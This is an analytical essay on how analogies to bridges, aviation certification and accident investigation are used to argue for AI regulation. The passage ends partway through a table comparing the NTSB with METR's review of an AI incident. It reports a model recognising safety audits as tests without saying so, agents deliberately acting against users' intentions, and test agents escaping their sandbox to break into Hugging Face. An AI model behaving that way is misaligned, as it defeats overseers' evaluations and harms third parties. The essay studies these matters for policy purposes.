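# Analogies in AI policy: aviation, nuclear regulation and a second intelligent species

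## Arguments from analogy about AI rules, and how to test them

People often use comparisons to argue about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that because regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, someone should certify a powerful AI model before the public can use it. Others argue that because nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence, nobody should train the largest models without one. A third argument is that humans took charge of the planet from animals that were stronger and faster but less clever, so an AI cleverer than humans might take charge from us. Each of these is an analogy, an argument that because two things are alike in some respects, what is true of one is also true of the other. The familiar case, such as aviation, is the source, and the case the conclusion is about, here AI, is the target. A difference between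 source and target that weakens the conclusion is a disanalogy.

Many of the disputed proposals are pre-emptive rules, which bind developers before the harm in question has occurred. Certification is official confirmation that a particular product or design meets a safety standard. A licence is official permission to carry out an activity, such as running a reactor, that would otherwise be illegal. A company could therefore hold a licence to train AI models and still have to get each model certified. The proposals usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

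One argument of this kind has had a good deal of use in the British Parliament. ControlAI, a civil society organisation that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024. Its policy advisor García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, sets the argument out in three lines, which come to this:

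1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. Those sectors face strict safety standards.
3. So AI should face strict safety standards too.

The supporting examples are bridges, new drugs and aircraft. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign's statement by February 2026, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. That is not evidence that this argument persuaded them, since the briefings contain several others.

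In a campaigner's guide, García Martínez names two ways to attack the argument. A critic can attack the second line by arguing that the standards in those other industries are excessive or unwarranted. Or a critic can attack the first line, and with it the step to the conclusion, by arguing that AI is not similar enough to bridges and aircraft. This is right but incomplete. The second line describes what governments do, while the conclusion is about what they ought to do, so the argument also needs an unstated premise that the existing standards are worth having. A critic who calls those standards excessive is attacking that premise, not the second line.

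But the argument depends heavily on two vague phrases. Any two things are comparable in some respect, and the first line doesn't specify which. "Strict safety standards" is just as vague, since it could mean an independent design review, a certificate, a licence, resident inspectors or a flat prohibition. A legislator could accept all three lines and still not know what to write into a bill.

### Recommending a rule and describing a thing

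ControlAI's argument is meant to support a rule. So are most comparisons with aviation and nuclear power, which people use to argue that we should handle danger from AI the way we handle it in those industries. Other comparisons describe AI itself. Someone who calls AI a tool or a new species makes a claim about its nature or likely behaviour, and needs further premises to reach a rule. The second species argument, that AI smarter than humans could take control from us as humans took it from other animals, is descriptive. So is the comparison with electricity, which presents AI as a general-purpose technology, one that the whole economy uses.

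According to *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of recent studies, Oster, McCaleb and Mishra arrange descriptions of AI on a spectrum from tools and systems, through organisms and humans, to superhuman and mythical beings. The further along the spectrum a description falls, the more independence it attributes to AI and the more worry about control comes with it.

Describing what AI resembles settles little about how to regulate it. Chainsaws and rifles are both tools, but governments treat them very differently. Someone who accepts that AI resembles a rival species might want a ban, a treaty, or a research programme on how to live with it. A descriptive analogy fails if it is false of AI, while an analogy that recommends a rule fails if the rule never worked well in its original field, or worked for a reason that is missing in AI.

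Some words need scrutiny because they describe an AI system and also imply an analogy. Calling a system a "product" sounds like plain description, but it also brings in product safety law and the assumption that the risks begin when the system goes on sale.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

The "product" example comes from Matthijs Maas, who collected 55 comparisons for AI in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. He groups them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a substitute for labour, the new electricity) and how it affects the world around it (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk). He also describes five stages at which such comparisons can affect what happens to a technology.

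Analogies first influence the people who invent and invest in a technology. Some scholars argue that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors dropped its early model, the EV1. Second, analogies influence research on a technology's effects, since the label helps determine which disciplines study it and what methods they use. Third, they help put a problem on the political agenda or keep it off. Campaigners who focused on horrifying injuries helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but the same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".

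The fourth stage is policymaking, where a frame makes some problems and remedies easier to see than others. Maas objects to the "product" frame because product safety law does not cover risks that arise while a model is still in development. It also deals poorly with damage to fundamental rights, which is hard to describe as harm to a consumer. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, highlights Maas's account of an older case, "cyberspace". The US military described the internet as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and this helped to justify the creation of US Cyber Command.

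The last stage is in legislatures and courts, where the choice of analogy can determine who is liable. American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, and may get none if the court likens it to an author. In the copyright suits over AI image generators, the artists who sued called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the technology compared the programs to an art inspector who measures a painting in every possible way and keeps only the measurements.

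Metaphors seem to have a real but limited effect on decisions. Much of the evidence consists of historical cases in which a metaphor accompanied a decision, and it is hard to show that the decision would have been different without it. Experiments provide better evidence. In a 2011 study that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style remedies, although a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, cites psychological work suggesting that metaphors persuade most when the topic is complex and the audience is unfamiliar with it and anxious, and counts AI among such topics.

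Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. He ends by suggesting that anyone who uses one ask which features it emphasizes, which it hides, what other metaphors were available, and what each would mean for regulation. This is sensible advice for labels but too lenient for arguments. Someone who says that AI needs a licence because reactors need one is claiming that the reasons for licensing reactors also apply to AI, and that claim can be false.

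### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. A source, S, and a target, T, share some known features, P. S has a further feature, Q, so T plausibly has Q or something close to it. In ControlAI's argument, S is the group of high-risk industries, T is AI, P is the danger they have in common, and Q is the need for strict safety standards.

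The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a kind of similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. An AI model therefore does not need to resemble an aircraft, but the comparison with aviation does need a matching set of relations: a maker who knows the product, a passenger who cannot inspect it, and a regulator who can.

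In 1921, John Maynard Keynes supplied a useful vocabulary for analogies. The positive analogy is the list of features that source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy is the list of known features of the source that we don't yet know whether the target shares. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid these out as a table with one column for each case. Its rows show likenesses and differences between the cases, and its columns show what causes what within each case. With AI, the neutral analogy deserves at least as much attention as the other two. For example, one important question is whether a test before release predicts an AI system's later behaviour as well as a test flight predicts an aircraft's. A list of only known likenesses and differences can leave that question out.

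Counting likenesses does not show how strong an argument from analogy is. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey exactly the same logical rules. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with gathering.

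A true and relevant similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it slightly more plausible that Mars once had life. Mars today is colder than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica. But cold is bad for living things, so the argument is weaker for life on Mars today than for life on Mars back then.

Hesse therefore set three conditions for an argument from analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities, the shared features must be causally linked in the source case to the feature the arguer wants to carry over, and the cases must have no known essential difference. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's view, this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

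Her conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He had no causal theory connecting the shared properties to this one, and he then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Whether a difference is essential also depends on what the argument is for. Aircraft fly and AI models do not, which would matter a great deal to an argument about runways but is irrelevant to one about certification.

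Paul Bartha's 2010 "articulation model" keeps only what is sound in this and sets two conditions. First, the source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature the arguer wants to carry over, which Bartha calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means there is no critical disanalogy. The arguer therefore has to find out why the claim is true in the source before knowing which similarities and differences to look for.

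British courts reasoned in much this way long before. In 1932 the House of Lords held a drinks manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after finding a dead snail in her ginger beer. Part of the reason was that she had no chance to examine the contents before they reached her. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The courts grouped these cases by whether the injured person had a chance to examine the product, which was central to the rule's purpose, even though a lift looks more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

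The philosopher John Norton argues that there is no universal rule of analogical inference, and that each argument from analogy depends on local facts about the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a milder view, that criteria can help as long as nobody mistakes them for a logic. It also distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and making the idea more probable by some amount. Roughly, a legislator needs only the first to hold a hearing but needs the second to pass a statute, and many analogies about AI are good enough to justify a hearing.

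### What historians add

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard studied American decisions in which officials had misused a precedent under pressure, and in *Thinking in Time* (1986) they proposed some simple routines for slowing down. As Donato (2024) describes the main one in *A Framework for Foresight*, officials first list what is known, what is unclear and what they presume about the present situation. When someone brings up a precedent, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) turns these five headings into five questions.

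The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* recommends that presidents use Ernest May's one-page test for analogies. The person using it writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and labels the columns "similar" and "different". Anyone who cannot find at least three entries for each column should consult a historian. Counting entries would be a hopeless way to measure an analogy's strength, but May used the test to slow people down, and it makes enthusiasts for an analogy write down some differences.

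Neustadt and May's favourite example of good practice is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers raised several precedents and examined them, which Neustadt and May thought unusual. Kennedy was reluctant to attack partly because he thought a surprise air strike on Cuba would resemble Pearl Harbor. The advisers also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped them as less instructive. Donato grants that it would be simplistic to credit the peaceful outcome to a skilful use of history. One success, chosen by Neustadt and May themselves, is also weak evidence for their method, and failures in the use of analogies are better documented.

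Vietnam is the case that scholars have studied most closely. For *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified documents on the American decisions of 1965. He argues that three precedents can explain what Washington chose: Korea, where American troops had thrown back a Communist invasion from the north; Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had beaten the French in 1954. Officials used these precedents to reach decisions as well as to justify them, and often reasoned poorly with them. According to a reviewer of Khong, the precedents had the most influence when officials were rejecting options.

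According to one reader's published notes on *Analogies at War*, a second-hand source, the Korea and Munich analogies made it easy for officials to see the Viet Cong as an outside aggressor moving on the south, and to believe that fighting now would prevent a longer war later. The notes give the American Civil War and France's own war in Vietnam as the better precedents. In Bartha's terms, officials had found a true likeness (a Communist north and a non-Communist south) but did not check whether Vietnam shared the feature on which the Korean conclusion depended, an army crossing a border to conquer another state. The French precedent, associated with Dien Bien Phu, was also available at the time, but it did not prevail.

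Anyone who accepts the Munich comparison will also treat a request for more evidence as a repetition of the original mistake. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British government likened Egypt's President Nasser to Hitler. Mumford (2015) quotes a passage in which the British side anticipates the reply that it might be better to wait until Nasser had shown his intentions, and answers that this was the argument that won in 1936. Arguments for early rules on AI can take the same form. Waiting is sometimes a mistake, but the analogy cannot establish that by itself, because the doubter wants evidence on whether the two cases are alike.

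A bad analogy does not prove that a policy is bad. Neustadt and May faulted President Truman for the false parallels he drew when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, but, according to a review of their book in The New York Review of Books, they supported his initial decision to send troops. An AI bill may likewise deserve to pass even if the aviation analogy used to support it is a bad one.

### Five questions

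The test below combines ideas from these works. None of them contains the list in this form, and it differs from Neustadt and May's five headings.

1. **What exactly is the conclusion?** "AI should be regulated like aviation" is too vague to test. The conclusion has to say who must do what, at which moment, and what happens if they do not.
2. **What did the source's rule do, when did the authorities adopt it, and at what cost?** People often remember a rule as stricter, earlier or cheaper than it was. This is where ControlAI's critics can dispute the second line of its argument.
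3. **Which feature of the source made the rule work?** This is Bartha's prior association, and Hesse's reading down the column. It is the question that Washington's officials skipped in 1965.
4. **Does AI have that feature?** The honest answer may be yes, no, or nobody knows yet. If it is no, there is a critical disanalogy. If nobody knows, the feature belongs to the neutral analogy, and a case for finding out is stronger than a case for copying the rule.
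5. **Does an equally good precedent point elsewhere?** The Stanford entry counts a clearly superior rival among the things that can defeat an analogy. A rival that is merely as good is enough to show that the choice between them needs some other argument.

The questions change slightly for a descriptive comparison, such as the one between AI and a second intelligent species. The source case may have no rule, so the second and third questions become what happened there and why. To answer the first, the reader has to separate the prediction about AI from any policy the speaker attaches to it.

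A legislator with time for only one question should probably ask the third, because it is the hardest to answer from a briefing note and no one can begin to answer the fourth without answering it first.

### The questions applied to a bridge

García Martínez's simplest example is a bridge. Its builders must show that it can bear several times the greatest load they expect, and regulators and independent experts review the design. She adds that no one accepts a bridge built on intuition, and asks why we should accept an AI system built that way.

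The first step in testing the bridge analogy is to specify its conclusion, because a bridge goes through two kinds of check. Reviewers examine the design before construction, and inspectors may put heavy vehicles on the finished structure before it opens. ControlAI describes standards that companies must meet before "building and deploying" critical systems, which covers both checks. Applied to AI, they would lead to very different laws. A law based on design review would stop a company from training a model until it had shown that the model would be safe, while one based on the load test would allow training but require the model to pass a test before release. The argument examined here uses the load test to conclude that a developer must pass an equivalent test before releasing a frontier model.

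Bridge safety rules have a less flattering history than the example suggests. In February 1878 a government inspector ran heavy locomotives over the new railway bridge across the Tay in Scotland, measured how far the girders bent, and passed it for passenger trains. In December 1879 it fell in a gale with a train on it, and everyone on board died. The inspector's test was sound for the weight of trains, but the designer had made no special allowance for wind. The British authorities settled on a standard wind pressure for railway bridges only after the collapse. A rule that is pre-emptive for the next bridge may therefore exist only because an earlier one fell. Following such a rule takes the builder time and extra material, but the structure should then stand for decades.

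A load test on a bridge works only under certain conditions. Let L be the greatest load that engineers expect and S the load at which the bridge would fail. Engineers want S/L to be well above 1, say 3. For that ratio to be meaningful, they must be able to estimate L in the same units as S. A bridge that holds 300 tonnes must also hold 100, and engineers must understand the structure well enough to know what a result under one load implies for others. The bridge must stay more or less as it was on the day of the test. It must also not behave differently because someone is testing it, which engineers can take for granted with a bridge.

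Frontier AI does poorly on nearly all of these. A general model has no greatest expected load, L, because the range of requests and settings is open-ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) argues that analysts should often examine the people, procedures and machines together, since the outcome depends on how they interpret and act on a model's output. Good behaviour also differs from strength, because a model may refuse a dangerous request a hundred times and then comply when someone rewords it. After the test, the developer may update the model, and its users may connect it to new tools.

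ControlAI's own briefing offers the best evidence against the bridge analogy, because it describes how poorly AI is understood. In it, García Martínez recommends telling parliamentarians that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a network on data and its abilities emerge without anyone having programmed them. She quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. He was guessing on a podcast, but few researchers would claim to understand AI nearly as well as engineers understand a girder. This lack of understanding makes people want a load test for AI, but it also makes one hard to design. The problem is even worse for a review before training, when there is no finished model to examine and no theory good enough to predict what training will produce.

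The analogy's unwritten condition, that the thing being inspected can't tell it is under test, also fails. *AI Safety Briefing*, a campaign leaflet, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Mythos Preview, which found that in 29% of safety audits the model recognised that it was under test without saying so. This doesn't mean the model cheated, but an inspector who wants to infer its ordinary behaviour from its test behaviour must now rule out that it acted differently because it recognised the test, which no bridge inspector has ever had to do.

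One feature of the bridge analogy does carry over to AI. Someone independent checks the evidence before a bridge opens because drivers cannot examine it themselves and the builder has money at stake in opening on time. Users of an AI model cannot examine it before using it either, just as the woman could not examine her ginger beer, and the developer has money at stake in releasing it on time.

AI rules could also follow other precedents. Drug regulators, for instance, rely on staged trials, which may suit a product whose workings nobody fully understands. A stronger rival precedent is how authorities treat the spreadsheets and other general software that engineers use for bridge calculations. They generally check the bridge and not the software. By that precedent, governments should regulate the hospital or power grid that uses AI, and not the general model. This fits the federation's point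 about context, and it is a serious argument against testing models at all. The argument fails when the harm doesn't come through a supervised use, such as when a private user gets help with a weapon or a model does damage while still inside the laboratory. Testing a model just before release would also be too late to prevent harm in the laboratory.

So the bridge analogy supports a review before release when the public will rely on a frontier model that it cannot examine and rules on particular uses would come too late. In that review, someone competent and independent of the developer would assess the evidence about specified dangers. The analogy does not support a numerical safety margin, treating a passed test as proof of safety, or a ban on training.

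## Aviation: certification, accident investigation and incident reporting

People who want governments to regulate AI like aviation may mean any of four things. An authority could certify each frontier model before release, as aviation authorities certify each type of aircraft. An independent board could investigate serious AI incidents. Staff at AI companies could report near misses without fear of punishment. An international body could check how well each country supervises its own developers. Aviation has all four practices, but they work for different reasons, so whether each would work for AI has to be judged separately.

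### Rules that came after crashes

Aviation's history is weak support for making rules before harm occurs, although campaigners usually cite it for that purpose. Powered flight began in 1903. *The Road to Regulation* (2002) notes that the United States had no federal rules for it until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, eighteen years after the first passenger died in an aeroplane crash. Accident figures from before the Act are poor. An encyclopedia article, *United States government role in civil aviation*, repeats a claim from the *Aircraft Year Book* that barnstormers, pilots who toured the country selling stunts and rides, caused 66% of fatal accidents in 1924, but the aircraft industry produced the yearbook and had an interest in blaming them. According to the safety historians Stolzer, Halford and Goglia, Congress acted as the growth of flying made the public more aware of accidents.

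Commercial interests, as well as crashes, motivated the Act. Companies that hoped to make money from flying pressed for federal standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's short biography of the first federal aviation regulator. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, against more than 170,000 in 1929, so although the Act came late for pilots, it was in place before many of the public flew. It is aviation's best example of a pre-emptive rule.

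The new regulator, a branch of the Commerce Department, licensed pilots and mechanics and inspected aircraft. In 1927 it issued its first type certificate, to a three-seat biplane. The rate of fatal airline crashes stayed high after the laws of the 1920s, according to Congressional Digest. By a commonly quoted count, there were 51 in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The rate then fell over several decades as designs, maintenance, navigation and the rules improved.

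Most of the later American reforms followed particular accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1931: an airliner loses a wing over Kansas | 8 | The government starts to publish the causes of crashes |
| 1956: two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon | 128 | Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 |
| 1974: an airliner hits a mountain near Washington | 92 | Confidential incident reporting, 1976 |
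| 1978: an airliner runs out of fuel near Portland, Oregon | 10 | Training in how crews communicate |
| 2018 and 2019: two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crash | 346 | Closer supervision of delegated certification, 2020 |

Even a disaster did not always produce a quick response. The Grand Canyon collision happened in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart and crews had to watch for each other. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967, only after two more collisions in the spring of 1958, each between an airliner and a military jet.

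The main exception is an international agreement, the Chicago Convention, which delegates from 52 states signed in December 1944. They were planning for post-war traffic, not responding to a particular crash. The convention set common principles for civil flying and led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1947.

Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) acknowledges that many of aviation's safety advances came in response to catastrophes, and argues that AI can learn from those disasters without waiting for its own. This is partly right, because governments can copy the institutions that aviation built after its crashes. But most aviation rules also contain detailed knowledge of how aircraft fail, and studying plane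 crashes doesn't reveal how AI models fail.

### How an aircraft type gets its certificate

For a new American airliner, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The maker applies, and the FAA settles which rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
2. The maker and the FAA agree how the maker will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
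3. The maker does the work. Its engineers load a wing far beyond anything it should meet in service, and trace what would happen if each system failed. FAA staff check the results, or employees of the maker do so on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. The factory needs a separate approval, and so do each finished aircraft, the airline and the pilots.
5. Supervision continues. Airlines report defects, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which obliges owners to make a repair or stop flying.

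The FAA says that certifying a new type can take five to nine years.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a comparable scheme for the largest AI projects, in which a developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment. The deployment approval resembles a type certificate, but the training approval has no real counterpart in aviation, because a company may design and build a prototype without the FAA's approval and needs permission only to fly it.

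### One in a billion and one in ten

Regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and any combination of faults that could cause one must be "extremely improbable". Under American and European guidance, that means a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

Engineers derived this number from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, which is one per ten million hours. The engineers assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

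10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

The target applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The world's airlines fly very roughly 100 million (10⁸) hours a year. If every aircraft had one kind of catastrophic failure exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the expected number of catastrophes would be 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. With 100 such kinds of failure, it would be ten a year. The actual number is much lower because most systems fail less often than the limit allows. The calculation excludes pilot error, bad weather and missiles.

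Nobody could confirm such a figure by test flying, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup fails equally often, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, provided the failures are independent. A shared power supply, or a bug in both computers, would make that chance far higher.

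*Bounding the Black Box*, a 2026 paper on certifying AI, cites the one-in-a-billion figure as proof that very complex systems can have a measurable safety threshold, and associates it with DO-178, the standard for aircraft software. But DO-178 doesn't assign software a failure probability. Code doesn't wear out like a pump, so regulators ask for evidence of how the maker wrote and checked it, with the most evidence needed where a fault could be catastrophic. If regulators don't assign a failure rate to ordinary aircraft software, they are unlikely to be able to assign one to a large neural network.

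Advocates of AI rules sometimes compare the aviation target of one in a billion with experts' estimates of the danger from AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The higher estimate is 100 million times the aviation target, so society appears to tolerate a far greater risk from AI than it would accept from an aircraft.

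The ratio of 100 million is arithmetically correct, but it compares figures in different units. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour for one kind of failure in one aircraft, while the 10% AI estimate is the chance of a single event that would affect everybody. If that 10% is spread evenly over a century, or about 877,000 hours, it comes to about 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is about 100 times the aviation limit. Neither ratio accounts for how many people would die.

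The two numbers also come from different kinds of evidence. Engineers count part failures over many hours of use, and if the rate is wrong, airlines will find out and correct it. The 10% is a judgement about an event that has never happened, from people who disagree widely. It may still be a good reason to act, just as people insure their houses without knowing the exact chance of a fire, but a regulator cannot test a model against it. The comparison does support the more modest point that an aircraft maker has to justify its safety figure before it sells anything, while no AI developer could produce a comparable figure, high or low.

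### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

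Several safeguards had failed. Boeing made the MCAS software much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, yet it persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, some of whom complained of pressure from managers. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives blamed concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA.

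After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. Despite this estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, probably more strongly, because a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Under a draft bill in Congress by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, specialised outside auditors with a state licence would audit large developers twice a year and have some protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That is better than letting developers' own employees certify their models, though an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would have some of the same reasons to be lenient.

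The crashes also show a danger in approving updates. The FAA certified the MAX as a variant of a 1960s aircraft, so it concentrated on what had changed. AI developers update their models far more often, so a regulator that could not repeat its whole review each time would have to decide which changes mattered.

*Bounding the Black Box* claims that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is defensible only if "failure" means departing from the specification. MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, largely did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous. With frontier AI, the problem arises before anyone can check the software against a specification, because nobody can fully specify what a general model should do.

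### Does AI have what makes certification work?

Aircraft certification depends first on engineers understanding the physics well enough to predict, from a limited set of tests, how an aircraft will behave in conditions they did not test. Nobody can yet make such predictions reliably for a frontier model.

Certification also depends on designs that stay the same. AI meets this condition better than aviation in one respect, because every copy of a model can be identical, while no two aircraft quite are. But customers connect a model to tools and data that its developer never saw. Developers also replace their best models within months, so a review of five to nine years would end after everyone had stopped using the model.

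Airlines also give regulators a steady supply of failures that people survive. For example, when one engine stops, the crew can land on the other, and engineers can then examine the failed part. These near misses are worth studying because they often have the same causes as major accidents. AI has survivable failures too, but nobody knows whether they share causes with the catastrophes that people fear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

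Finally, a crash hurts the companies responsible, because it kills the airline's customers and crew and frightens passengers away from the manufacturer's other aircraft. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) examined how aviation was adopting AI and found caution where others had feared a race to lower safety standards. Because aviation is heavily regulated, this finding is poor evidence about companies that build frontier models under much lighter rules. Even in aviation, the incentive to avoid crashes has limits. Boeing had promised one airline $1 million off each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new about the plane. AI companies also lose from scandals, but more of the harm may fall on people who are neither their customers nor their staff. IAPP reports that three American state laws on frontier AI cap a company's liability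 at between $1 million and $3 million.

Frontier AI therefore cannot currently be certified in the sense that an aircraft is. Airworthiness directives are easier to apply to AI, because they require only that a regulator can recognise a dangerous fault and order the product out of use. Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's computers could even be quicker than grounding a fleet, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. A House bill of July 2026 would create a power similar to these directives. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order leading companies to slow or shut down models that it considered too dangerous.

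Aviation can also serve as a precedent for leaving general models unregulated. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) used commercial aviation as a case study and concluded that agencies should govern AI in the sectors they already regulate. The FAA knows far more about cockpit software than a new AI agency would. But an AI system can do serious damage before anyone uses it in a regulated sector, as happened in July 2026.

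### How independent investigation began

The Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to make the causes of accidents public. According to *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000), the department published detailed reports at first but switched to half-yearly statistics after the industry protested. The study examines how the press helped to change that policy.

In the Senate debate that followed, both sides compared airlines to railways. Senator Bratton of New Mexico pointed out that the government published its findings on rail accidents, and asked for the same for airlines. His opponents replied that the law barred anyone from using rail accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit, and that air accident reports had no such protection. This difference was real, but Congress could remove it. Others said that since railways had run for 70 years without regulation, airlines should also have some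 time without it.

The case for secrecy had some merit. Senator Bingham of Connecticut described a crash that investigators could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot told them in confidence that both men had been drinking, which he probably would not have said in public. But the department was also promoting the industry. In January 1930, airline employees destroyed the wreckage of a fatal crash overnight with permission from a department official, who explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public." The department also admitted that it had given findings to airlines while withholding them from victims' families. It relented only after a crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in America.

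Today's system separates the confidential testimony from the public findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967, investigates American air accidents but does not regulate airlines. After a crash, its staff take control of the wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts, but not lawyers, to work under the board's direction. The board can compel testimony. It publishes the facts, names a probable cause and recommends changes. The purpose is to prevent future accidents. Courts may not admit the board's report in a claim for damages, so victims have to establish liability separately.

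Because the board can only recommend, its advice sometimes goes unheeded. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The FAA's failure to act on earlier advice about avoiding collisions contributed to the accident, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September 2026 the board judged the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 new recommendations unacceptable. The board's independence did allow it to criticise the regulator in public.

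### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. No law assigned an independent body to investigate the cause. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the company ran its own investigation, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and others. OpenAI also invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour.

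METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is open about the terms. They differed from an air accident inquiry in nearly every respect:

| | NTSB after an American air crash | METR after the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | The board decides | Seven questions, and dates that OpenAI set |
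| Evidence | Wreckage, recorders, power to compel testimony | Data and interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Time | Usually a year or more | Three investigators, six days on site |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

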